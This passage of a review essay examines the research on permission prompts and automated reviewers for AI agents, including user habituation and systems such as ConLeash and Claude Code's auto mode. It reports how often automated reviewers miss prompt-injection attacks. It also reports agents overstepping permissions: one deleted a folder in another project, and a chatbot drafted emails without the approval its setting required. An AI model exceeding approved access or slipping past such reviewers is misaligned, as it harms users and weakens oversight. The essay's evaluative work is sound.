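This lesson should carry over to agents, perhaps in a stronger form. Users of the privacy tool had formed their habit over years of using other software, but an agent's users can form it in a morning of using the agent. If the prompts to run the tests and to delete a database have the same box and buttons, approving 40 harmless requests trains the user to approve the 41st. A serious request could look different and have buttons that name the outcome, such as "Delete 14 files" and "Keep them". This format would lose its effect if the software also used it for routine requests.

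### Defaults and position

*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments with 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. The site showed different cookie notices in rotation, so the groups who saw each notice should have been similar.

Pre-ticked boxes had the largest effect. One notice listed categories of cookies, such as marketing and analytics, with a box for each. Among visitors who accepted or declined every category, 1,153 of 1,380 accepted when the boxes started ticked, but two of 1,239 did when the boxes started empty. Utz and colleagues compared these results with three million records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies notices to websites.

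| Source of the data | Accepted all, boxes ticked at the start | Accepted all, boxes empty at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment on one shopping site | 83.6% | 0.2% |
| Cookiebot records from 2,000 sites | 98.8% | 5.6% |

Cookiebot's customers chose their own defaults, so the visitors in its two columns may have differed. The experiment doesn't have that problem, and its result means that more than four in five of these visitors gave an answer that depended on how the boxes were set when the notice appeared. Neither percentage is a good guide to what people wanted.

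Most visitors seem to have clicked just to get rid of the notice. The median time to answer was four or five seconds for simple notices and seven or eight for those with a list. In a follow-up survey, 44 of the 61 people who had clicked said they clicked because the notice annoyed them, and 13 said they clicked out of habit. However, these respondents were unusual, since only 0.37% of eligible visitors took the survey.

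Colour had a smaller effect. On a notice whose only button was "Accept", highlighting the button raised acceptance from 39.2% to 50.8% on mobile devices and from 21.1% to 26.9% on computers. Gerber, Stöver and colleagues later tested colour, a social cue and a timer on 167 people and found no significant difference in which buttons they clicked, though requiring people to opt in did reduce acceptance. Their experiment was probably too small to detect an effect of the size Utz and colleagues found for colour on mobile devices. If it had only four equal groups, it could reliably detect only differences of about 30 percentage points or more, nearly three times that effect.

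Position mostly affected whether people responded at all. A notice in the bottom left corner got a response from 37.1% of visitors, compared with 2.9% for a thin bar across the top. Utz and colleagues suggest that the corner notice got more responses because it covered what people were trying to read, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that people thought more about their choice. A permission prompt already stops the agent until someone answers, so moving it around the screen would achieve little.

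Suppose designers change an approval prompt so that pressing Enter refuses an agent's request instead of approving it. At first this would stop some harmful actions and many useful ones. But a person who sees the prompt 50 times a day and wants the work to continue would soon learn the new keystroke, and the default would then have little effect.

Defaults probably matter more for standing rules, which people rarely set or revisit. When a user chooses "don't ask again", the rule can cover one exact command or every command that begins the same way, and it can last for a session or indefinitely. Most users will probably keep the default scope, so a narrow one would protect them without requiring more of their attention.

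### What Android users understood

Android phones used to list everything an app could do on a single screen before installation. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users online and watched 25 others choose and install apps. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions when they last installed an app. In the laboratory study, where the figure didn't depend on memory, four of 24 people looked at them. Ten more knew the list existed but didn't look, and ten had never noticed it.

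Three of the ten who knew about the list said they used to look at it but had stopped. About 90% of apps showed such a list at the time, so people could learn little from it about whether an app was unusual.

Felt and colleagues also tested whether people understood the permissions. Each respondent saw three permissions, drawn from a set of 11, and chose what each one allowed an app to do. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one. Eight of 302 respondents (2.6%) got all three right, and the average score was 21%. At least one correct option appeared in 53% of the answers.

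Many of the people who answered wrongly seem to have read the large heading and skipped the small label beneath it. The permission to call phone numbers directly appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card (31.8%) as knew that it let the app place calls (35.3%). People could misread an agent's prompt in the same way if they read only the description at the top. A heading such as "File operation" fits both reading and deleting, so someone who reads nothing else can't tell which they are approving. If the heading were "Permanently delete 14 files", a hurried reader would at least know the main fact.

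Some apps now ask for a permission when they need it, for instance when the user first tries to record a voice message. The timing hints at the purpose of the request, which the old list didn't do. The laboratory study by Felt and colleagues gives some reason to expect better comprehension in context. Participants explained the permissions of an app they had recently used on their own phones, and 24% showed competent, though imperfect, understanding. But the online quiz tested different people in a different way, so the difference between its 3% and the laboratory study's 24% can't be taken as the benefit of context.

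An agent's prompt also appears at the moment of use, but the user has less information about the reason for it. A person who taps the microphone button knows why the app is requesting microphone access. An agent that asks to read a settings file halfway through a bug fix has chosen that step itself, and the purpose may not be obvious to the user. Asking at the moment of use therefore helps most when the request follows directly from something the user just did.

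Six of the 25 laboratory participants had learned from some kind of review what a permission meant or why an app requested it. Felt and colleagues suggest that the minority who understand permissions could protect everyone else through such reviews. Reviews could also work for the tools and extensions that people add to an agent, because many users share them, but not for a command that an agent has just written for one person's project, because nobody else has seen it.

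### Changing how a warning looks

Designers can try to keep people noticing a warning by changing how it looks. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and declined further after that. The decline was smaller when the warning's appearance changed each time. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017), many of the same researchers found that the changing design kept its advantage through a five-day experiment.

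Less brain activity doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions, since familiar things take less effort to recognize. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) therefore tested behaviour over a longer period in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. They asked students to install and rank three apps on their own phones every weekday for three weeks, using an app store the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested.

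Four of the permissions, such as deleting the user's photos or recording sound at any time, were dangerous. The students had to pass a quiz on identifying these four and were instructed not to install any app that requested them. A student who approved such a request therefore hadn't paid attention or had decided to ignore the instruction, and is unlikely to have misunderstood the danger.

The 102 students who took part on at least half the days saw an average of 4.7 permission lists a day, and 37% of the lists contained a dangerous permission. The list always looked the same for some students, while for others its colour, symbols or animation changed, with 16 variations in all.

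| Appearance of the warning | Miss rate at the start | Miss rate after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 13% | 45% |
| Changing | 13% | 24% |

The changing design prevented about two-thirds of the decline. This is the best evidence for any remedy aimed at habituation, because it was collected on people's own phones over weeks instead of minutes.

The statistical model that Vance and colleagues fitted allows a rough estimate of the speed of the decline. Each additional warning lowered the odds of a refusal by about 2.7% with the fixed design and 1.2% with the changing one. The odds therefore halved after

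$$\frac{\ln 2}{0.027}\approx 26 \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{\ln 2}{0.012}\approx 58$$

warnings respectively. The students took more than a week to see 26 warnings. A developer whose agent asks 50 times a day would see that many by lunchtime, and would reach 58 the next morning.

That extrapolation is probably too pessimistic. The students' 26th warning came in their second week, so warnings and days increased together, and the model can't fully separate their effects. Some of the decline may have come from boredom with a three-week chore. Refusing an app also meant finding another, and students who ignored a warning may have noticed that nothing bad happened. The model also includes some recovery after a day or more without warnings. The evidence for recovery is weaker than for the decline, since it is statistically significant only in a one-sided test (the two-sided p-value would be about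 0.06).

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from varying the warning. Several variations used animation or other features to attract attention, while the fixed design was plain. A warning that was always animated might also have done better than the plain one, at least for a while. Separating the effect of variation from that of a striking design would require a third group who always saw the most striking version.

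Varying every agent prompt at random seems a poor idea, even if it would slow habituation. People who review commands all day rely on finding the file name or the amount in the same place each time, and an animation that is tolerable five times a day could be maddening at 50. It would be better to keep routine prompts plain and change their appearance only when an action is unusual. Vance and colleagues didn't test that design, and it works only if the software can tell which actions are unusual.

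### Forcing people to look

A dialog can also make people deal with the important part before they can approve. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, designed five ways to do this:

- a moving highlight that led from the approval button to the important text;
- text that reappeared gradually over four seconds;
- text that people had to sweep with the mouse;
- text that they had to type out again;
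- a second box that asked them to look at the text.

All five held up only the risky choice, so people could refuse or close the dialog at any time.

In one experiment, paid online workers thought they were reviewing games on unfamiliar websites. One site asked them to install a program, and some of them saw a publisher name that contained a clue that something was wrong. The best designs for this request cut the share who chose the less safe option by up to half. A second experiment, with a request for excessive permissions, found effects of a similar size but had fewer participants. The workers believed their own computers were at risk, which makes these results more convincing than those of experiments where participants risked nothing.

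A third experiment tested whether designs that force attention still work after repetition. Participants answered the same dialog many times in quick succession, while the designs drew their attention to a field that contained nothing useful. The field then changed to show information they needed. Participants who had seen the researchers' preferred designs were two to three times as likely to notice the change immediately as those who had seen an ordinary dialog.

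The benefit persisted after repetition, even though participants had just learned that the highlighted field was worthless. However, Vance and colleagues report in their review of earlier research that only 14% of users in this experiment noticed the change immediately. If that figure describes the ordinary dialog, two to three times as many would be 28% to 42%, and most people would still have missed the change.

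The same group's follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), compared four frequencies of exposure to the dialog. According to the same review, when the dialog appeared more often, the share of people who immediately noticed a change fell to a third. Neither experiment followed people over days or weeks, so they don't show whether forced attention would still help in an agent user's second month. People who retype a file name every day may learn to copy the letters without thinking about the file.

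Forced attention also costs time. The formula from Herley's argument, introduced earlier, shows how much depends on where a designer uses it. Suppose a four-second delay lets people catch an extra 20% of harmful requests. If it applies to every prompt and one in 1,000 is harmful, it is worthwhile only if

$$4 < 0.001 \times 0.2 \times H,$$

which means that a harmful request would have to cost more than 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours. If the delay applies only to requests that a filter has flagged, and one in ten of those is harmful, the threshold falls to 200 seconds. *(The catch rate and both prevalences are invented.)*

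Forcing people to pay attention is therefore reasonable for a few serious requests a week, but a bad choice for everything an agent asks. It also helps only if the text they have to read contains the information they need to decide. A developer could retype `npm test` perfectly and still not know that someone had changed the script it runs. Interrupting people also isn't always better than a milder measure. In HAT-Lab, the alert that interrupted people's work did not clearly outperform a constant reminder.

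### Steering people without explaining

Designers usually hope that a clearer warning will lead to better decisions because people understand it. An experiment published in 2015 tested the warning that Google's Chrome browser shows when it can't confirm that a connection to a website is private. The Chrome security team had two separate goals, which were for people to understand the threat and to stay away from the site. eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings* reports that the team replaced text at an eleventh-grade reading level with text at a sixth-grade level, and that comprehension barely improved.

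People's behaviour changed much more. Felt, who worked on the redesign, gives the results in her slides. Help Net Security's *Browser security warning redesigned with partial success* identifies the three designs.

| Warning | Sample size | Share who heeded it |
|---|---|---|
| Old design | 4,551 | 30.9% |
| Unsuccessful redesign | 4,075 | 32.1% |
| Successful redesign | 4,644 | 58.3% |

The difference between the first two designs could be due to chance, but the difference between the last two is far too large for that. The successful version made the safe choice attractive and the unsafe one unattractive, a method the team called opinionated design. According to Felt, it "works where text fails". After Chrome adopted the new design, the share of people who heeded the warning in daily use rose from 37% to 62%.

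The study is strong evidence that visual steering can change what people do without changing what they know. Whether that counts as success depends on how often the warnings are correct. These percentages include people who turned back from safe sites. If nearly all such warnings are false alarms, as Herley argued in 2009, most of the additional people who turned back gave up something harmless, though missing one web page is usually a small loss.

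An agent's user would face needless refusals much more often. Take the reviewer from the section on attention, with a $d'$ of 2, and suppose that steering cuts the miss rate from 68% to 42%, the same drop that the successful redesign achieved in the share of people who ignored the warning. If the reviewer can't tell requests apart any better than before, the cutoff has to fall from about 2.47 to 1.79, which raises the false refusal rate from 0.7% to 3.7%. With 50 safe requests a day, the reviewer would needlessly refuse almost two a day instead of one every three days. This is an illustration, since the browser study didn't measure $d'$ and its warnings weren't all correct.

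Steering users toward one answer also requires evidence that the answer is better. A browser that blocks a page at least has a definite reason to recommend turning back. An agent's software often asks for approval because it cannot determine whether the user wants the action, so a prompt that made refusal look like the right answer would be recommending it without evidence. Steering makes sense when there is good evidence that the action would cause harm, though blocking the action may be better.

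### Warnings that most people heed

The largest field study found that people often heed security warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) used anonymous usage data from Chrome and Firefox to study responses to more than 25 million warnings. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked through. The Chrome figure for private connections is as reported in Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings*.

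| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful software or a fraudulent site | 10% | 25% |
| Connection may not be private | 33% | 70% |

People heeded 75% to 90% of the warnings about harmful software and fraud. By comparison, only 17% of people looked at Android's list of permissions, and Claude Code users refuse at most 7% of prompts, according to Anthropic's figures. Akhawe and Felt concluded that security experts should not give up on communicating with users.

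False alarms may explain why people took connection warnings less seriously than the other kind, since regular visitors to a legitimate site with a faulty certificate have good reason to continue. The difference between the browsers is harder to interpret because people choose their own browser, and the two groups may have differed in technical knowledge or in the sites they visited. The low rate at which Chrome users heeded the connection warning is consistent with the later redesign study, in which about 31% heeded the old version.

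In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field*, Reeder, Malkin, Egelman and colleagues (2018) asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users, just after they had responded to a real warning, why they responded as they did. Users gave many reasons, which varied with context. Unlike some earlier researchers, Reeder and colleagues found no single dominant failure, such as habituation, that prevented good decisions. They concluded that further progress would require correcting many smaller misunderstandings.

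Asking people for their reasons on the spot avoids relying on faded memories, but it probably undercounts habituation, because someone who dismissed a warning without reading it may still offer a sensible explanation, and may even believe it. Still, the study is useful evidence against assuming that everyone who proceeds has stopped paying attention. Some developers who approve an agent's command at a glance will likewise know the project well enough to judge it correctly.

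The browser results and the app store experiment are compatible if habituation depends on how often people see a prompt. Vance and colleagues note that people typically see security warnings infrequently, whereas their students saw about five permission lists a day, and the miss rate more than tripled with the fixed design. An agent that asks for approval 50 times a day would show people about ten times as many prompts as those students saw. Habituation may therefore be a serious problem for permission prompts even if it is a minor one for modern browser warnings.

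People also lose less by heeding a browser warning than by refusing an agent's request. Few people want to visit a website once they know it is fraudulent, and they can usually find what they were looking for elsewhere. An agent's user has asked for the work, and each refusal delays it. Changing the colour or wording of an agent's prompts will not make people refuse 75% of them, and a refusal rate that high would be undesirable because most of the prompts are legitimate.

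A more realistic aim is a separate warning that appears rarely and only when the software has specific evidence of harm. Yan's experiment did not test such a warning, because participants saw the same description of an action whether or not the automated reviewer had flagged it. A warning that also gave the reason for suspicion might work better, if the reason was usually right.

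## Tests of agent permission systems that ask less or explain more

Warnings can be rare and distinctive only if the software handles most routine actions without asking the user, and designers have proposed several ways to do that. Most tests of these designs so far used stored or invented requests, so they are better evidence of how many prompts a design could remove than of how well people would judge the remaining ones.

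### What proposals and products ask of the user

Michael and Roesner compared 21 proposed permission systems, published between 2024 and 2026, with five commercial agents. These were the Claude chatbot, the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. They tested the commercial agents in May and June 2026 by granting whatever access each one allowed, giving it tasks, and then trying to withdraw the access.

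| How the user sets permissions | Proposals (of 21) | Commercial agents (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No setting | 5 | 1 |
| Plain language | 6 | 0 |
| Labels that mark data as private or public | 3 | 0 |
| Choice from a fixed list, such as allow, ask or block | 5 | 4 |
| Structured rules or program code | 3 | 0 |

*(One proposal counts twice because it accepts both plain language and a choice from a list.)*

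The proposals and the commercial agents also enforce permissions differently. In 12 of the proposals, ordinary code checks each action against the policy, so the same action always gets the same answer. Only three proposals rely on the user to judge actions as they come up, whereas four of the five commercial agents do.

Michael and Roesner conclude that the commercial agents often force users to choose between two extremes, either answering frequent prompts or leaving decisions to an automated reviewer that they can hardly inspect or adjust. In the Claude chatbot, users could not be sure which of the two they had chosen. With email drafts set to "Needs approval", the chatbot created a draft without asking, and its log recorded that no approval was required. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and told Anthropic in July. Someone who had picked that setting would naturally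 assume that the chatbot had not acted if it had not asked for approval.

Revoking a permission was also difficult. Old Claude Cowork sessions kept their access to files, and Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke it in the app. The proposals do worse here, since only six of the 21 clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

The comparison covers the systems' features but not their results. A user can regret a rule even when code enforces it perfectly. This may have happened to some of Yan's participants, who let more overreach through when they had written their own rules.

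### Predicting the user's answer

A permission system can ask less often by predicting the user's answers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025; not the Wu and colleagues who surveyed developers) asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant. In each scenario, the assistant asked to share data with a tool, such as a bank or a travel service. Participants could choose to share always, share this once, refuse this once or never share.

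The predictor first looks for other people who gave answers similar to the user's and works out what they would probably decide. It passes the most reliable of these results to a language model, along with the user's own past decisions and a short description of the user, including age, education and attitude to privacy. The model then predicts whether the user would share the data and gives a confidence score. The software could act on confident predictions and send the other requests to the user.

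| Past decisions available | Agreement with the person | Refused requests that the predictor would grant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| From one to four scenarios | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| All | 85.1% | 15.2% |

As a baseline, a program that always shared would have agreed with people 69% of the time, because they chose to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions. Without any history, the predictor agrees with them slightly less often than that, although it correctly refuses some of the requests that people refused.

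Wu and colleagues also scored the predictor only on "always" and "never" answers, which made up roughly 45% of the total. This left out the cases where people had wanted to be asked again, which were probably the hardest.

If the predictor acts only when it is very confident, its accuracy rises to 94.4%, but it decides just 25.9% of requests. Out of 100 requests, it would get one or two wrong and leave 74 to the user, which would be a modest relief for someone who faces 50 prompts a day.

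The predictor's errors were also spread unevenly across users. Accuracy averaged 97.6% for the fifth of users it predicted best and 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst. For one person, who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others, it was 49%, no better than chance. People who decide case by case are the hardest to predict, and they may also care most about the answer.

A system that learned to predict people's decisions perfectly would also repeat their bad ones. In some scenarios, the assistant asked for data that the task did not need. Participants shared it about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task needed it, and still shared it about 38% of the time when they recognized that it was unnecessary.

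The gap between 78% and 38% suggests that people would refuse more unnecessary requests if they understood what a task requires. But those who recognized the unnecessary data may already have been more careful, which could also explain the gap. The participants supplied the answers but never used the predictor, so nobody knows whether they would have noticed or corrected its mistakes.

### Turning one answer into a wider rule

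Software can also use a user's answer to one request to infer what they want more generally. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a platform to compare ways of involving users in permissions, and tried six permission assistants on it. As Yan describes it, one of these turns a decision about a single request into a broader rule.

Brigham and colleagues give the example of an email that asks the agent for the details of a family reunion. The sender may or may not be a relative, and only the user may know. Suppose the user approves sending the details to a cousin, and the assistant turns this into the rule "share reunion details with relatives". A week later someone writes claiming to be an uncle. The software now has a rule that seems to fit, so it may not ask, although the user never decided anything about this person. *(The cousin, the uncle and the rule are invented.)*

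The evaluation used three scenarios and three synthetic responders, programs that play the user. Brigham and colleagues found that user input could greatly strengthen privacy and security, that help from a model could reduce the user's mental effort, and that no design was best everywhere. Yan adds that, with simulated users, a broad rule might not fit a later case.

These results come from synthetic responders, so they aren't evidence of how people behave. A simulation can show what would happen if a user approved everything after 30 prompts, but not whether real users do so. Synthetic responders also don't get tired, so simulations must use a proxy for mental effort, such as the number of questions answered. These simulations are useful for finding designs that fail even with an ideal user before paying for a study with people.

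### Reusing an approval only within limits

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that also turns answers into rules but lets the user choose how broadly each rule applies. It addresses a weakness of "Always allow" for tools connected through MCP, a common standard for giving agents access to tools. Products usually attach this permission to the tool's name, so a user who always allows a search tool because the agent needs a price list from the sales folder also allows it to search the rest of the disk.

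ConLeash handles each proposed action in four steps:

1. A language model classifies the action by where its data comes from, where the data goes, whether the data is sensitive, and what the action does, such as reading, writing or deleting.
2. Ordinary code compares this description with the user's earlier approvals and with any absolute limits the user has set, such as "never send files outside this project to external recipients".
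3. The software blocks an action that breaks an absolute limit, runs one that an earlier approval covers, and asks the user about anything else.
4. The prompt offers approvals of different breadth, for instance for one file or for its whole folder, and the answer becomes a rule for later actions.

An earlier approval $b$ covers a new action $a$ only if $a$ is no broader in any of the four respects. Write $s$ for the source of the data, $d$ for its destination, $t$ for its sensitivity and $E$ for the set of effects. Then

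$$a \sqsubseteq b \iff s_a \sqsubseteq s_b \;\wedge\; d_a \sqsubseteq d_b \;\wedge\; t_a \subseteq t_b \;\wedge\; E_a \subseteq E_b .$$

Permission to read files in the sales folder covers reading a price list there. It doesn't cover deleting the list, because only reading was approved, or searching the home folder, because that extends beyond the sales folder.

In a test on 984 artificial sessions, ConLeash's decisions matched the reference answers in 98.2% of 3,538 steps. But Li and colleagues produced those answers by simulating ConLeash's own procedure, so the score measures how consistently the language model classifies actions, not whether the limits match what users care about.

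Another test of ConLeash replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. Of the 1,435 tool calls, 291 went beyond what the user had approved earlier. ConLeash detected 278 of these (95.5%), while Claude Code's auto mode stopped six (2.1%).

A developer who moves on to a second project may want the agent to go beyond what was approved earlier, so the results don't show that auto mode misses 98% of harmful actions. Li and colleagues point out that auto mode has a different purpose, which is to look for actions that are dangerous in themselves. In one session, an agent that had been working in one project deleted a folder in another. Auto mode allowed this as a local file operation. ConLeash would have asked for approval, though only the developer could judge whether the question was worth asking.

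The 278 detections amount to five to six prompts per session, and nobody knows how many a user would have refused. Classification took 4.69 seconds per call, or more than two minutes in an average session, though Li and colleagues expect that storing results in advance would remove most of the delay.

### What 16 people did with ConLeash

Li and colleagues also had 16 participants supervise replayed tasks, half with ConLeash and half with an ordinary prompt that offered "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompt. With ConLeash, their earlier approvals let 41.9% of tool calls run without a new prompt. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash.

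With ConLeash, participants also reported a better understanding of what they were authorizing (median rating 5 out of 5, against 4). The reported p-value of 0.032 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. There was stronger evidence that participants were more confident the agent would stay within what they had intended (5 against 3, p < 0.001).

One of the researchers moderated each session over video, which may have made participants more careful and more favorable toward the new design. Before the study, 13 of the 16 participants had said they at least sometimes chose "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts, but they rarely did so in the moderated sessions.

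Four of the six tasks used in the comparison included actions outside the task, such as emailing confidential revenue figures to outside contractors, so the study could have measured misses. Li and colleagues report which kinds of permission people chose, but not how many of these actions they approved under each design. ConLeash may let people refuse actions that "Always Allow" would have let through, but the study doesn't show that they refuse them.

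Participants also wrote 48 absolute limits in their own words, and ConLeash enforced 45 of them correctly. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague for the software to interpret. People often talk this way, so a product would need to tell the user when it can't interpret a limit.

### Leaving the decision to an automated reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode removes far more prompts than the other designs. An automated reviewer checks actions that the user's own rules don't settle, looking for any that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks an action, the agent tries a safer route or asks the user. The reviewer is supposed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of those actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

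On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, except for users who had already chosen another setting. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

Anthropic bases its case partly on the experiment in which the reviewer blocked 89% of dangerous commands. It also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test the reviewer with artificial attacks placed in records of real coding work. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, and Apollo tested it again, partly with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The share of all attacks that the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%.

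On the unseen attacks, the improved reviewer caught about half of those it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. If it had also started from a 12% miss rate there, the new rate would be

$$0.5 \times 12\% + 0.02 \times 88\% \approx 7.8\%.$$

Most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks, but a reviewer can also catch more attacks by blocking more actions overall, and Anthropic gives no false refusal rate for the improved version. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included at least one block. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the reviewer is useful in practice, but the figure doesn't show how many of those blocks were correct. Anthropic also warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in daily use, because the attacks were designed to make the reviewer fail.

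Willison objects to the 11% of dangerous commands that still got through, but he worries less about accidents than about malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. Anthropic cites a test of that risk by the company Trajectory Labs, in which none of 72 attack scenarios, each tried ten times, succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode.

That test is weak evidence that the reviewer stops attacks, though, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The result mainly reflects the models' own resistance to these particular attacks.

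Willison prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm. This approach can be combined with automated review. If an automated reviewer misses 11% of dangerous commands and agents attempt 100 of them, about 11 will run, and the damage depends on what those 11 can reach. Anthropic also advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, which implies that automated review is not enough everywhere.

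As a further safeguard, auto mode returns to manual prompts after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If it wrongly blocks 0.4% of legitimate actions, as Anthropic had reported earlier, 20 false blocks would take about 5,000 actions. A session that reaches 20 blocks much sooner probably has a specific problem. The agent may keep attempting something risky, or the reviewer may keep misjudging one kind of work. The user, who may not have seen a prompt for hours, has to work out which it is. They may not decide well, since Yan's participants approved nearly half of the overreach that an automated reviewer passed to them.

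### Showing effects, approving plans and undoing mistakes

A prompt can also describe what an action will change, instead of showing the command. ConLeash partly does this. When an agent wants to email a report, the prompt lets the user limit which files the agent may attach and who may receive them. Participants may have had a better sense of what they were authorizing because of these descriptions, but ConLeash also offered different choices, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

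A list of effects is accurate only to the extent that the software predicts them correctly. A request to make a payment or send an email already specifies the effects, but for `npm test` the software would have to read the script, or run it on a copy of the project, to list the files that would change.

Asking once about a plan reduces prompts further. In *AC4A* (2026), Sharma and Grossman describe a system that infers the access an agent needs from a task or plan. The user can also write a permission in plain language, such as access to the calendar for July, and correct the system's version before it takes effect. If the agent later needs more access, the system refuses and shows what is missing. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, treats the task itself as the approval. A request to send Bob $100 would authorize only that transfer, whereas current systems usually authorize transfers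 in general.

Both designs turn a plan or a task into a limit on what the agent can do. Without such a limit, an agent can depart from a plan that the user has read and accepted. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, so at least some people engage with them. But in Chen and colleagues' experiment, plans did more to prevent problematic actions than to help people correct the ones that still occurred. An enforced plan would stop some of those remaining actions even if nobody noticed them, provided the permissions were narrow enough.

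Making actions reversible reduces the harm from a mistake, not the number of mistakes. Let $p$ be the prevalence of harmful requests, $m$ the miss rate, $H$ the harm from one of them and $u$ the share of that harm that the user can undo in time. The expected loss per request is

$$p\,m\,H\,(1-u).$$

In a made-up example, a reviewer who misses 40% of harmful requests but can undo three-quarters of the resulting harm is left with the same amount of harm as one who misses 10% and can undo none. But someone has to notice the damage before it can be undone. The closest test with people is Fleck and Mitroff's picture search, which gave participants a key for correcting mistakes. They corrected their own slips within moments, which is easier than discovering a week later that an agent deleted the wrong folder.

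The table lists the designs by how directly anyone has tested them with people.

| Design | Kind of test | Effect on misses | Effect on number of prompts | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | With people: 48 supervised agents on live websites | Fewer problematic actions, with less gain in correcting them | One approval can replace many, but only by design | Whether turning the plan into enforced permissions helps |
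| Reusing approvals within limits (ConLeash) | With people: 16 participants; also stored sessions | Not reported for people; the software detected 95.5% of steps beyond earlier approvals | 41.9% of tool calls ran without a prompt | Whether people refuse the unwanted actions it asks about |
| Showing effects instead of commands | With people only as one part of ConLeash | Not measured separately | None by itself | Whether better understanding leads to fewer harmful approvals |
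| Automated review (auto mode) | Software on artificial attacks, and on the commands shown to 1,053 testers | Misses on attacks fell from 12% to 7% | Large reduction, but no published count | False refusals after the changes, and how well people judge what comes back to them |
| Predicting the user's answer | Stored answers from people who never used the predictor | It would grant 15.2% of requests the person refused | 25.9% fewer if it acts only on confident predictions | Whether users would notice its errors |
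| Turning one answer into a wider rule (Janus) | Simulated users only | No evidence about people | No evidence about people | How often real users would regret the rule |
| Making actions reversible | With people in picture search, not with agents | A correction key cut misses of rare targets from 31% to 10% | None by itself | Whether users notice damage in time to undo it |
| Treating the task as the approval (PAuth) | A proposal, with no test on people | Unknown | Could remove most prompts | How well software can infer what a task authorizes |
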